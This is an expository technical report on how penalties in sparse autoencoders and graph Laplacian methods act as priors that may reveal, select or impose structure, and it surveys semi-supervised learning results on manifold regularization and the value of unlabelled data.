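# Structural priors on learned features: lessons from semi-supervised manifold learning

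## Learned features, prior assumptions and the question of revealing or imposing

A structural prior is an assumption about how the parts of an answer relate to one another, which an analyst builds into a learning method through a penalty or the method's architecture. For example, the analyst might assume that similar photographs deserve similar labels, or that the subject of a text changes slowly from word to word. In the 2000s, researchers in semi-supervised learning expressed such assumptions as graphs, and theorists worked out when they help and when they mislead. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside neural networks, now build similar assumptions into the tools they use to extract "features" from a network. In both fields, a method that assumes a structure can return that structure even when the data do not contain it.

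In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, now focuses more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons include a growing need to investigate unwanted behaviour in models, and a concern that outputs and written reasoning will show less of what a model is computing. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

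### Activations, features and superposition

A neural network processes its input in layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of d numbers, called the activation, for each input, or for each token (a word or piece of a word) if the input is text. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron. Early researchers hoped to interpret neurons one at a time, but this often fails because many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

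Researchers therefore look for features, meaning properties of the input that the network represents in its activations, in any geometric form. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition. It requires that the geometric structure predict the presence of a concept, and that changing the structure also change the model's behaviour with respect to that concept.

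The linear representation hypothesis supplies the simplest geometric form. It holds that each feature is one direction φᵢ in the space of activations, so that an activation x is roughly a weighted sum:

x ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + αₘφₘ

The weight αᵢ is the strength of feature i on that input. The strong version is that every concept is best represented this way, and the weak version is that only some are. Linear probes (simple classifiers that predict a property from the activation) and steering along single directions support the weak version. Other features appear to lie on curves, which is evidence against the strong version.

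Superposition is the further hypothesis that a network represents many more features than it has dimensions, so that m is much larger than d. The feature directions then cannot all be orthogonal, though in a high-dimensional space a great many can be nearly so. This causes interference between features. Suppose every direction has length one and the inner product of any two is at most ε in absolute value. Projecting x onto φⱼ gives αⱼ plus an error from every other active feature, each at most ε|αᵢ| in size. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once, because the four error terms from five active features stay small, while the errors from thousands can add up to more than αⱼ itself.

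Neither hypothesis is settled. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons with mixed responses can arise without superposition, and that the tools built to undo superposition can find interpretable features even where there is none. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the research company Goodfire goes further, arguing that researchers misread the classic examples from the image network InceptionV1. After ordinary architectural improvements, with model size and training data unchanged, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and its audits of language models are preliminary. Still, superposition is a premise of the methods below, and plausible output from them does not confirm it.

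### Sparse autoencoders

A featurizer is any method that breaks activations into candidate features. The most common is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) describes the SAE as the inverse of the linear representation hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, features add up to an activation, and the SAE is meant to recover the features from the sum.

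An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength zⱼ, zero or positive, for each of a large number of units called latents. The decoder holds one direction dⱼ for each latent and adds the directions up, weighted by the strengths. Training adjusts both parts to make the following quantity small, on average over many activations:

‖x − Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, increases in proportion to the strength of each active latent, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. Without the penalty, an SAE with more latents than dimensions could reconstruct x in countless ways, most of them meaningless. The reason for preferring sparse solutions, according to a primer on SAEs in *Position* (2025), is that a dataset may span many concepts while a single sentence or image contains few.

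Counting the active latents would measure sparsity more directly, but the count doesn't change when the strengths change slightly, so it provides no useful gradient for training. With the L1 penalty, training could halve every strength and double the length of every decoder direction, which would halve the penalty without making the latents sparser or changing the reconstruction of x. Researchers prevent this by fixing each decoder direction at length one. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest latents for each activation, with k commonly between 32 and 150. A typical SAE has several times as many latents as the activation has dimensions.

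### Few labels and many unlabelled points

Semi-supervised learning starts from a different shortage. A hospital may have a million scans and a specialist's diagnosis for two hundred of them. In symbols, there are a few labelled pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ is −1 or 1, and many further points xᵢ with no label. The graph-based approach makes every point a node, joins similar points by edges with weights Wᵢⱼ, and looks for a vector f with one score fᵢ per node. The scores should agree with the known labels and differ little between strongly connected nodes. The second requirement uses the smoothness energy

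fᵀLf = ½ Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)²

where L = D − W is the graph Laplacian and D is the diagonal matrix that holds the sum of edge weights at each node. Some versions, such as the one in *Consistent Semi-Supervised Graph Regularization for High Dimensional Data* (2020), hold the scores at the labelled points equal to the labels. Others allow for wrong labels and minimise a sum, Σ(yᵢ − fᵢ)² over the labelled points plus λfᵀLf.

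### Why a penalty is a prior

The sum just given has a second reading, in which λfᵀLf is a statement about which scores were probable before anyone looked at a label. Suppose that each label equals the true score plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². Suppose also that the analyst assigns every vector of scores the prior density

p(f) ∝ exp(−(γ/2) fᵀLf)

This is a Gaussian with mean zero and precision matrix γL, the precision being the inverse of the covariance. Bayes' rule multiplies this density by the probability of the labels given f. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

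−log p(f | y) = (1/2σ²) Σ(yᵢ − fᵢ)² + (γ/2) fᵀLf + constant

Multiplying this function by 2σ² does not move its minimum, and gives the squared error plus λfᵀLf, with λ = γσ². Minimising the penalised error is therefore the same calculation as finding the most probable f. A large λ corresponds to assuming noisy labels or a strong prior.

The density above does not integrate to one, because adding the same constant to every score leaves fᵀLf unchanged. *Probabilistic Embeddings with Laplacian Graph Priors* (2022) fixes this by adding a positive diagonal matrix to L, which makes the sum a valid precision matrix. The prior in *Nonparametric Bayesian label prediction on a graph* (2016) has precision matrix c(L + n⁻²I)^q, where n is the number of nodes, so the added term shrinks as the graph grows. When q = 1, c has the same role as γ.

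A three-point example shows how such a prior depends on the graph. If the points are joined in a chain, 1–2–3, with edge weights of one, the scores (1, 1, 1) have energy 0 and the scores (1, 0, 1) have energy 2. With γ = 3, the prior makes the first vector e³, or about 20, times as probable as the second. If a single edge between points 1 and 3 replaces both edges, both vectors have energy 0 and the prior makes them equally probable, even though the data haven't changed.

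The source of the graph therefore matters. If the analyst computes the weights from distances between data points, the prior encodes the geometry of the unlabelled data, as *Posterior Consistency of Semi-Supervised Regression on Graphs* (2020) sets out. But any side information that can be expressed as an undirected graph can also serve as a prior, and the algebra works whether or not the graph is accurate.

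The equivalence also holds outside graphs. *Regularized Laplacian Estimation and Fast Eigenvector Approximation* (2011) gives the two standard cases from linear regression. A penalty on squared coefficients corresponds to a Gaussian prior, and a penalty on absolute values corresponds to a double-exponential prior, which has a sharp peak at zero. The SAE's L1 penalty is the second case. For a single latent, if the projection of x onto the decoder direction is a, the best strength is a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 2, a feature whose true strength is 5 gets a strength of 4, and one whose true strength is 0.8 gets zero. This effect, called shrinkage, is one reason some SAE designs keep the k strongest latents.

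Sparsity can also change what a latent appears to mean. Barez and colleagues describe a latent for "starts with S" that does not activate on the word "short". Representing both features separately would require two active latents, but if training tilts the decoder direction of the "short" latent towards "starts with S", that latent can represent both. A linear probe, which has no sparsity penalty, still detects the initial S, so the gap comes from the SAE rather than the network under study.

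Different penalties express different assumptions about which latents go together. In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), the latents form blocks, and a double-exponential-type prior on the length of each block gives a penalty that switches whole blocks on and off. Even a standard SAE makes an assumption about how latents are related. *Priors in Time* (2025) proves that four common designs have priors under which the latents at one token are independent of those at the next, because their sparsity terms add up token by token and a sum in the penalty is a product in the prior. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, make the same point about image models, which handle a picture as a grid of patches. Shuffling the patches does not change the value of the standard objective. When they replace independence with a prior built from a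 graph over the patches, the smoothness energy appears in the SAE's training loss by the same algebra as above. An analyst who adds a structural prior to an SAE is therefore replacing one assumption with another.

The equivalence holds only for the single most probable answer, not for the rest of the distribution. For example, a random draw from a double-exponential prior almost never contains an exact zero, although the most probable answer under that prior usually contains many. A trained encoder also only approximates the most probable answer, because it makes one quick pass instead of solving a separate problem for every activation.

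### Revealing, imposing and choosing

In this report, a prior **reveals** a structure if the structure can also be detected without that prior or predicts facts that the prior did not contain. A prior **imposes** a structure if a wrong prior would have produced a result that looked just as good.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model arranges the months in a ring, and trains a featurizer with a penalty that pulls each month towards the next and December towards January. The featurizer produces a neat ring. Its neatness alone is not evidence that the model itself arranges the months this way, because training optimised for it.

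The featurizer counts as revealing the ring if the researcher then runs principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance and uses no calendar, and the same ring appears. It also counts as revealing if moving an activation one step round the ring shifts the model's answer from June to July, because the penalty contained nothing about the model's answers. If the researcher instead scrambles the order of the months in the penalty, trains again and gets an equally neat ring with equally low reconstruction error, the featurizer has imposed it.

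A featurizer can impose a structure that the data also has. For example, the months may form a ring under principal component analysis, while the featurizer makes a ring out of any order it receives. The ring is then real, but the featurizer's output is not evidence for it. "Without that prior" means that the comparison method must lack the assumption in question, not that it must be free of all assumptions. No method is, and principal component analysis has its own.

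In a middle case between revealing and imposing, several descriptions fit equally well and the prior **selects** one of them. A ring of months lies in a plane, and can be described by any two perpendicular axes in that plane or by twelve latents, one for each month. A penalty that favours few latents will lead to the two axes and one that favours narrow latents will lead to the twelve, though neither description is false.

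This case may be common. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features recur when researchers train the same SAE twice on the same data from different random starting points. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that where concepts lie on curved surfaces, the runs may have found "different but equally valid decompositions". This could plausibly explain some of the instability, but probably not all of it. Frequent and clear features tend to recur and rare ones vary much more, as one would also expect if the training data contained too few examples of the rare ones.

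Reconstruction error may be equally low whether a prior chooses between valid descriptions or imposes a structure, but testing predictions about the model can distinguish the two cases. Rotating the two axes of the ring of months by thirty degrees still leaves July one step after June. If the ring is scrambled, June's neighbour may be November, and the model's answers will not match the ring's order.

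## How a graph Laplacian spreads labels to unlabelled data

The smoothness energy becomes a method of prediction once an analyst supplies a graph and a few labels. The standard version comes from *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions* (Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty, 2003). With two classes, labelled 0 and 1, the analyst goes through six steps:

1. Choose a distance between data points, such as the difference between two images' pixel values.
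2. Join each point to its near neighbours.
3. Give each edge a weight that falls with distance, at a rate set by a bandwidth σ.
4. Put the weights into the matrix W and form L = D − W.
5. Fix the scores of the labelled points at their labels.
6. Find the scores for the unlabelled points that minimise fᵀLf, and assign class 1 to every point that scores above 0.5.

Labels enter only at step 5. The first four steps determine the graph, and therefore the prior.

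### Building the graph

Step 2 commonly uses one of two rules. An ε-graph joins every pair of points closer than a chosen distance ε, and a k-nearest-neighbour graph joins each point to its k closest points. Song, Yang and colleagues (2021) note in their survey *Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning* that a badly chosen ε can leave the graph in disconnected pieces. If a piece contains no labelled point, every constant score on it has zero energy, so the method has no basis for choosing a class there.

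A large ε causes a different problem. According to Calder and Drenska (2024), in *Consistency of semi-supervised learning, stochastic tug-of-war games, and the p-Laplacian*, an ε large enough to connect the sparsest regions produces so many edges elsewhere that the weight matrix becomes hard to compute with. Nearest-neighbour graphs avoid this because points in sparse regions have longer edges. However, the nearest-neighbour relation is not always mutual, because an outlying point's nearest neighbour may have many closer points of its own. In an experiment on documents, Zhu and colleagues joined two documents if either was among the other's ten nearest, so a central document can have many more than ten edges.

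For step 3, a common choice is the Gaussian weight

Wᵢⱼ = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/σ²)

Two points at distance σ get a weight of 0.37, and two points at distance 2σ get a weight of 0.02. The bandwidth σ sets what counts as near. The analyst can also use a separate σ for each input dimension, so that some dimensions affect the weight more than others.

### Each score is an average of its neighbours

Step 6 has an exact solution. An unlabelled score fⱼ enters the energy only through the terms Wᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)², one for each neighbour i. Setting the derivative with respect to fⱼ to zero gives Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ(fⱼ − fᵢ) = 0, or

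fⱼ = Σᵢ Wᵢⱼfᵢ / Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ

At the minimum, each unlabelled point's score is therefore the weighted average of its neighbours' scores. A function with this property is called harmonic. An average cannot lie outside the range of its inputs, so every score falls between 0 and 1.

There is one such equation for each unlabelled point. Writing u for the unlabelled points and l for the labelled ones, and splitting the matrices accordingly, the solution is

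fᵤ = (Dᵤᵤ − Wᵤᵤ)⁻¹ Wᵤₗ fₗ

The analyst can also find the scores by starting from any guess and repeatedly replacing each unlabelled point's score with the average of its neighbours' scores until the values settle. This procedure is called label propagation because the labels spread one edge further with each round.

A third way to understand the scores is as probabilities. A walker starts at an unlabelled point and repeatedly moves to a neighbour, choosing each edge with probability proportional to its weight, until it reaches a labelled point. The score of the starting point is the probability that this labelled point has label 1. This is because the probability from any unlabelled point is the average of its neighbours' probabilities, weighted by the chance of stepping to each. These are the same equations as above, with the same fixed values at the labelled points.

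The random walk helps explain when the method works. Calder and Drenska point out that if clusters are well separated and labels are not too rare, the walker will probably meet a label in its starting cluster before it leaves. When labels are very rare, the walker wanders so long that its starting point hardly matters.

### A chain of five points

Suppose five points form a chain, 1–2–3–4–5. Point 1 has label 0, point 5 has label 1, and the others have no label. If all four edges have weight one, the averaging equations are f₂ = f₃/2, f₃ = (f₂ + f₄)/2 and f₄ = (f₃ + 1)/2. The scores rise in equal steps of 1/4 along the chain, so point 3 is exactly on the threshold of 1/2.

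Now suppose that the analyst reduces the weight of the third edge, between points 3 and 4, to 0.1. The equation for the middle point becomes f₃ = (f₂ + 0.1f₄)/1.1, and the scores change as follows:

| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Third weight 0.1 | 0 | 0.077 | 0.154 | 0.923 | 1 |

Zhu and colleagues describe an electrical analogy that gives these numbers quickly. Each edge is a resistor whose conductance is its weight, and the chain has one volt across it. The scores are the voltages at the points. An edge of weight 0.1 has a resistance of 10, so the total resistance is 1 + 1 + 10 + 1 = 13. The voltage drops by 1/13, or 0.077, across each ordinary edge and by 10/13 across the weak edge.

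The labels are the same in both rows. The prediction for the middle point went from ambiguous to fairly clearly 0 because the analyst changed one edge weight.

Analysts rarely set a single edge's weight by hand, but their choice of bandwidth can have the same effect, because it determines how much a gap in the data affects the scores. If the five points lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 2, 3.82 and 4.82, joining every pair closer than 1.9 produces the chain, with a longer third edge. With Gaussian weights and bandwidth σ = 1, the third edge has about a tenth of the weight of the others, and the middle score is about 0.15. The score rises to 0.42 with σ = 2 and falls to 0.0002 with σ = 0.5.

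The analyst also can't use the energy to tell which weights are right. The minimum energy is 0.25 with equal weights and 0.077 with the weak edge, and the analyst could bring it arbitrarily close to zero by weakening that edge further. A low energy may mean that the labels fit the graph well, or only that the graph has a weak edge where the labels disagree.

### When the graph is wrong

Zhu and colleagues warned users not to "fully trust" the graph, and one of their experiments shows why. They took 1,100 images each of the handwritten digits 1 and 2, and computed weights from pixel differences with a single bandwidth. Most scores were close to 1, so the 0.5 threshold assigned most of the images to the digit 1. The ranking of the scores was still useful, and accuracy improved significantly when the researchers rescaled the scores to match the expected proportion of each digit, estimated from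 the labelled images.

The same method did much better than its baselines at sorting newsgroup posts by topic. The researchers suggested that this was because posts in a discussion thread often quote parts of earlier ones, which creates a chain of similar posts from one end of the thread to the other. A graph can use this chain to connect the posts at the ends, even if they have too little in common for a direct comparison to link them.

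The researchers also tried to learn the graph from data by adjusting a separate bandwidth for each of the 256 pixels. They adjusted the bandwidths to minimise the average entropy of the unlabelled points' scores, which is low when the scores are close to 0 or 1. They could not use the usual criterion, how well the model predicts the known labels, because the method fixes the labelled points' scores in advance. With 92 labelled and 2,108 unlabelled images, learning the bandwidths raised the accuracy of the simple threshold from 94.7 to 98.0 per cent. The images of 1 varied much less than the images of 2, and the learned bandwidths partly corrected for this.

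However, confident scores can also come from a bad graph. As the bandwidth shrinks towards zero, each unlabelled point takes its class from its nearest neighbour, starting with the points closest to a label. The entropy then falls to zero, even if the classes are wrong. In an artificial example with two grids of points, one slightly tighter than the other, the label from the tighter grid spread into the sparser one. The researchers prevented this by giving the random walk a small probability of jumping to any point in the data. This makes the entropy criterion usable but adds an assumption.

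### Manifold regularization

The harmonic solution assigns scores only to points that are already in the graph. If a hospital receives a new scan, it must add a node and solve the problem again, or use a rule of thumb such as copying the label of the nearest node. Belkin, Niyogi and Sindhwani (2006), in *Manifold Regularization*, addressed this by learning a function f(x) that accepts any input. With l labelled and u unlabelled points, they minimise

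(1/l) Σᵢ V(xᵢ, yᵢ, f) + λ₁‖f‖ₖ² + (λ₂/(l + u)²) fᵀLf

The first term is the average loss on the labelled points, for example the squared error. In the last term, f is the vector of the function's values at all l + u points, so the term is the smoothness energy again.

The middle term depends on a kernel K(x, x′), which measures how similar two inputs are. A Gaussian kernel, for instance, is a bump centred on x. The candidate functions are weighted sums of such bumps, and limits of these sums. If f has weights αᵢ on bumps centred at points xᵢ, its squared norm ‖f‖ₖ² is αᵀKα, where K is now the matrix of kernel values between those points. With a Gaussian kernel, functions that change abruptly have a large norm.

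Belkin and colleagues call the middle term ambient and the last term intrinsic. The ambient term measures smoothness across the whole input space, including regions without data, while the intrinsic term measures it only along the graph. For example, two points on neighbouring turns of a spiral are close in the input space but far apart along the data. The ambient term discourages giving them different predictions, but the intrinsic term allows it.

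The method keeps both terms for two reasons. The graph constrains the function only at the data points, so the intrinsic term alone would leave the problem without a unique solution. The data may also not lie on a manifold, in which case ordinary smoothness may work better. The parameters λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative weight of the two terms. With λ₂ = 0, the method ignores the unlabelled data and becomes standard regularized learning.

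### The representer theorem and the closed form

The space of candidate functions generally has infinitely many dimensions. The representer theorem reduces the search to l + u numbers, by showing that the best function always has the form

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢK(xᵢ, x)

with one bump on each labelled and unlabelled point. The proof splits any candidate f into a part built from these bumps and a remainder orthogonal to all of them. In this space of functions, the value f(xᵢ) equals the inner product of f with the bump at xᵢ, so the remainder is zero at every data point. It therefore changes neither the loss nor the smoothness energy, which depend only on values at the data points. It does increase the norm, so the best function has no remainder.

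With the squared error as the loss, the objective is a quadratic function of the weights α. Setting its derivative to zero gives the method called Laplacian regularized least squares:

α = (JK + λ₁l I + (λ₂l/(l + u)²) LK)⁻¹ Y

Here I is the identity matrix, and J is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each labelled point and a 0 for each unlabelled one. Y lists the labels, here −1 or 1, followed by zeros for the unlabelled points. If λ₂ = 0, the weights on the unlabelled points are all zero, and those on the labelled points are the standard least-squares solution. The unlabelled points therefore affect the prediction only through L.

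### Two experiments

Belkin and colleagues tested this method on 2,007 images of handwritten digits, 50 of which had labels. They used the normalized Laplacian, D^(−1/2)LD^(−1/2), which divides each score by the square root of its node's total edge weight before comparing it with the others. Over ten random choices of the labelled images, standard least squares misclassified an average of 23.6 per cent of the unlabelled images, while the Laplacian version misclassified an average of 12.7 per cent. The researchers built the graph without labels, so this improvement is good evidence that the geometry of these images is related to which digit they show.

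The gain was smaller in an experiment on spoken letters. Thirty people said each letter of the alphabet twice, giving 1,560 recordings. In each of 30 runs, one speaker's 52 recordings had labels and the rest did not. The average error on the other 29 speakers fell from 28.3 to 24.1 per cent. On 30 new speakers, whose recordings were not in the graph, it fell from 36.3 to 33.3 per cent. In a separate test, the new recordings came from the same speakers as those in the graph, and the errors on new and unlabelled recordings were similar. The weaker result on new speakers is therefore probably due to differences between speakers rather than a problem with extending the function beyond the graph.

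Improvements of this size are not guaranteed. *A Distribution Dependent and Independent Complexity Analysis of Manifold Regularization* (Mey, Viering and Loog, 2019) describes a setting in which the method can reduce the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor, ignoring logarithmic terms.

### What the smoothness energy approximates

The energy is a sum over pairs of data points. Suppose n points are drawn at random from a density p on a d-dimensional manifold, and edge weights are negligible beyond a distance of about ε. When n is large, the sum behaves like an integral over the manifold.

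For two points this close together, f(x) − f(y) is roughly the slope of f times their distance. Its square is therefore proportional to ε² times the squared gradient, |∇f|². The number of such pairs near a given location is proportional to p², because doubling the density gives twice as many points, each with twice as many neighbours. It is also proportional to ε^d, the volume of a small ball. Putting these together gives

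fᵀLf ≈ C n² ε^(d+2) ∫ p(x)² |∇f(x)|² dx

where C depends on the shape of the weight function. The energy is thus a penalty on the gradient, weighted by the squared density. Where the data are ten times sparser, the same slope costs a hundredth as much.

Zhou and Belkin (2011), in *Behavior of Graph Laplacians on Manifolds with Boundary*, prove a precise version for Gaussian weights. As the number of points grows and the bandwidth shrinks slowly enough, the rescaled energy converges to the integral times a known constant. They checked this on eight functions, using 1,001 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. The ratio of the energy to the integral was between 0.4420 and 0.4426, compared with a theoretical value of 0.4431. Because the points were evenly spaced, this check supports the constant but not the power of the density, which is supported only by the proof. The theorem applies to a fixed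 smooth function, so it does not guarantee that the function with the lowest energy is smooth, which becomes a problem when there are few labels.

In one dimension, if f is fixed at 0 on the left end of an interval and at 1 on the right end, the function that minimises ∫p²|f′|² has a slope proportional to 1/p². If the density is the same everywhere except in the third quarter of the interval, where it is lower by a factor of √10 (about 3.2), the function rises ten times as steeply in that quarter. Its values at the quarter points are then 0, 0.077, 0.154, 0.923 and 1, the same as in the chain with a weak third edge.

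The power of two comes from how the analyst builds the graph. Belkin and colleagues wrote their ideal penalty with the density p to the first power, which the standard graph does not produce. Zhou and Belkin show how to obtain other powers by dividing each weight Wᵢⱼ by (dᵢdⱼ)^α, where dᵢ is the total edge weight at point i. The penalty then has weight p^(2−2α). With the same data and labels as in the example above, the value at the midpoint is 0.15 for α = 0, 0.32 for α = 1/2 and 0.5 for α = 1, when density no longer matters.

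Using a nearest-neighbour graph also changes the power of the density p. If the bandwidth at each point is the distance to its k-th neighbour, it shrinks in dense regions in proportion to p^(−1/d). Substituting this for ε in the formula gives a weight of p^(1−2/d) instead of p², so the density cancels out in two dimensions. *Analysis of Semi-Supervised Learning on Hypergraphs* (2025) uses edges that can join more than two points, which gives a penalty that combines the second and higher powers of the density in proportions the analyst can adjust.

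The graph also affects predictions at the edge of the data. Many kinds of data have natural limits: a pixel cannot be darker than black, and a joint can only bend so far. Zhou and Belkin find that functions that minimise the standard penalty should be nearly constant in the direction perpendicular to the boundary. A prediction that levels off at the limit of a joint's movement may therefore reflect the penalty rather than the quantity the analyst wants to predict.

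### The manifold assumption and the cluster assumption

The penalty assumes that the data lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold and that the labels vary smoothly along it. Together these are called the **manifold assumption**, but some authors use the name for only one of them. Melas-Kyriazi (2020), in *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning*, uses it for the first. Natural images, for example, occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and that part is curved, since averaging two photographs pixel by pixel does not give a natural image. Song and colleagues use the name for the second assumption, that nearby points on the manifold have similar labels. The first can be true without the second, and Belkin and colleagues acknowledge that unlabelled data are unlikely to help if their distribution has no relation to the labels.

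The **cluster assumption** is that points in the same dense cluster tend to have the same label, so the boundary between classes runs through sparse regions. The data need not lie on a manifold. *A Spectral Series Approach to High-Dimensional Nonparametric Regression* (Lee and Izbicki, 2016) lists manifolds and clusters separated by sparse regions as different examples of structure in high-dimensional data.

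The manifold assumption and the cluster assumption can each hold without the other. Photographs of a head that turns steadily from left to right lie near a curve, and the angle of the head changes smoothly along it, so the manifold assumption holds. But if the photographs are evenly spread along the curve, no sparse region separates "facing left" from "facing right", and the cluster assumption does not help to find the boundary. Conversely, two round clouds of points that extend in every direction of the input space may satisfy the cluster assumption, although neither cloud is low-dimensional.

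In the integral, the gradient along the manifold expresses the manifold assumption and the factor p² expresses the cluster assumption. An improvement in accuracy does not show which assumption was responsible. One way to find out is to compare the graph method with a method that uses only one of them.

Belkin and colleagues made such a comparison, though for a different purpose. A support vector machine is a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the labelled points of both classes. The transductive version also tries to keep the boundary away from the unlabelled points, which applies the cluster assumption without a graph. They sorted about 1,000 university web pages into course pages and others, using 12 labelled examples. The error rate was 10.4 per cent for the standard machine, 5.2 per cent for the transductive version and 5.4 per cent for a version with the Laplacian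 penalty. The cluster assumption alone was therefore enough to produce the gain on this task.

On the ten-digit task, the transductive version had an error rate of 26.5 per cent, compared with 23.6 per cent for the standard version and 12.7 per cent for the Laplacian version. The researchers think the transductive version probably did poorly because its optimisation got stuck in poor solutions, so the comparison does not establish whether classifying the digits requires a manifold assumption.

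### What replaced these methods

Song and colleagues date the main period of graph-based semi-supervised learning and manifold learning to between 2000 and 2015. Deep learning then became dominant, including graph neural networks, which learn how to combine information from neighbouring nodes instead of averaging scores with fixed weights. For text and images, the usual approach today is to pretrain a large network on the unlabelled data and then adapt it using the few labels available.

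The older methods depended on a distance that the analyst chose in advance, and in the digit experiment the pixel distance was the weak point. A deep network learns its own representation, in which distances may be more meaningful. Manifold regularization was also hard to scale, because its closed-form solution requires inverting a matrix with one row for each data point. Doubling the data makes the inversion take about eight times as long.

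Graph methods remain useful where labels are scarce and expensive. Calder and Drenska cite recent applications in active learning for images, in which an algorithm repeatedly selects the next image for a person to label. Researchers have also added the Laplacian penalty to neural network training, including on hidden-layer activations.

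## When the shape of the data says something about the labels

Unlabelled images nearly halved the error rate in Belkin and colleagues' digit experiment, but they could have raised it if the images' geometry had been unrelated to which digit each image showed. Suppose a hospital's scans fall into two clear clusters because the hospital owns two makes of scanner. The smoothness energy will push the scores towards a constant within each cluster. If the diagnosis has nothing to do with the scanner, this makes the predictions worse.

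Graph methods therefore depend on a **link assumption**: that the distribution of the inputs contains information about the quantity to be predicted. From 2007 onwards, theorists published results that seemed to conflict on whether unlabelled data help, but they had assumed different links and different numbers of labels.

### Learning without a link

Mey and Loog (2019), in *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning*, describe a simple argument by Seeger for why a link is necessary. Suppose that parameters μ determine the distribution of the inputs, and separate parameters θ determine how labels depend on inputs. If the analyst's prior treats μ and θ as independent, Bayes' rule gives

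p(θ, μ | data) ∝ [p(θ) Πᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)] × [p(μ) Πⱼ p(xⱼ | μ)]

where i runs over the labelled points and j over all points. The unlabelled points appear only in the second bracket, which does not contain θ. A million more of them would teach the analyst about μ and leave the beliefs about θ unchanged.

Mey and Loog cite an argument by Schölkopf and colleagues that independence is plausible when the inputs cause the label, but not when the label causes the inputs. For example, smoking causes disease, and we can't learn how dangerous smoking is from the number of smokers. But a disease causes its symptoms, so the pattern of symptoms in a population may well help us infer who has the disease.

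Even when the shape of the data is unrelated to the labels, unlabelled data show which inputs are common, and therefore where mistakes matter most. Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, calculated how much this helps a very simple classifier, a threshold on a line with label 1 to its left and 0 to its right. The labelled points narrow the threshold down to the gap between the rightmost 1 and the leftmost 0. An analyst who doesn't know the density of the inputs can choose the left end of the gap, while one who does can choose the point that splits the gap's probability in half. For an error of at most 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, 300 labels are enough for the first method and 185 for the second. The ratio approaches two as the required confidence rises, and for small errors no method can do much better than the second in the worst case.

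This result doesn't depend on the shape of the density, because stretching and squeezing the line can make any smooth density uniform while still mapping thresholds to thresholds. Two clear clusters are therefore no more helpful than a flat density, unless the analyst assumes something about the labels.

Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that, without an assumption linking the distribution of the data to the labels, unlabeled data reduces the number of labeled examples needed by at most a constant factor for any class of classifiers. According to Mey and Loog, *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi, 2013) proves a slightly weaker version for noiseless labels and classes with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. The constant can grow with the VC dimension, so it isn't always small. The paper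 also gives a class with infinite VC dimension for which the conjecture is false.

### Ordinary regression already adapts to a manifold

*Statistical Analysis of Semi-Supervised Regression* (Lafferty and Wasserman, 2007) showed that when the inputs lie on a manifold, using unlabelled data to find it may be unnecessary. The paper studied predicting a number from a D-dimensional input, where the target function has smooth second derivatives. With n labels, the best mean squared error that any method can guarantee shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/(4+D)).

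This rate is very slow when D is large. Ignoring constants, 10,000 labels give an error of 0.215 when D = 20, and reaching 0.01 would take 10¹² labels. If the inputs lie on a manifold of dimension 4, the best possible rate has 4 in place of D, and 10,000 labels are enough to reach 0.01.

Lafferty and Wasserman built on work by Bickel and Li, who had analysed local linear regression on a manifold. This method predicts the value at x by fitting a linear function to the labelled points within a distance h. The linear fit misses the target's curvature, which causes a bias proportional to h². The variance is inversely proportional to the number of labelled points within reach. On a manifold of dimension d, that number is proportional to nh^d, whatever the value of D. The expected squared error is therefore about

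ah⁴ + b/(nh^d)

for some constants a and b. It is smallest when h is proportional to n^(−1/(4+d)), which gives an error proportional to n^(−4/(4+d)).

Choosing h this way requires knowing d, but the analyst can find a good h by trial. Lafferty and Wasserman fit the regression on half of the labelled data once for each possible dimension from 1 to D, using the best h for that dimension, and keep the fit that best predicts the other half. They prove that this achieves the manifold's rate up to logarithmic factors, without any unlabelled data.

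The proof assumes that the data are bounded, that the inputs lie exactly on the manifold, and that d is at least 4. The last condition is needed because comparing the versions on held-out labels adds an error of about √(log n / n), which would be larger than the rate in lower dimensions. The manifold also stays fixed as n grows, so h eventually becomes small enough that the points within reach of x all come from the same part of the manifold, even if another part passes close by.

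### The Laplacian penalty does not change the rate

Real inputs rarely lie exactly on a manifold, so Lafferty and Wasserman also asked whether the Laplacian penalty gives a faster rate when the inputs fill all D dimensions. They analysed a version of manifold regularization based on kernel regression, which predicts by averaging nearby labels. Let μ now be the fraction of points with labels, and γ the weight of the smoothness energy. To leading order, the penalty multiplies the variance by μ/(μ + γ) and the bias by (μ + γ)/μ.

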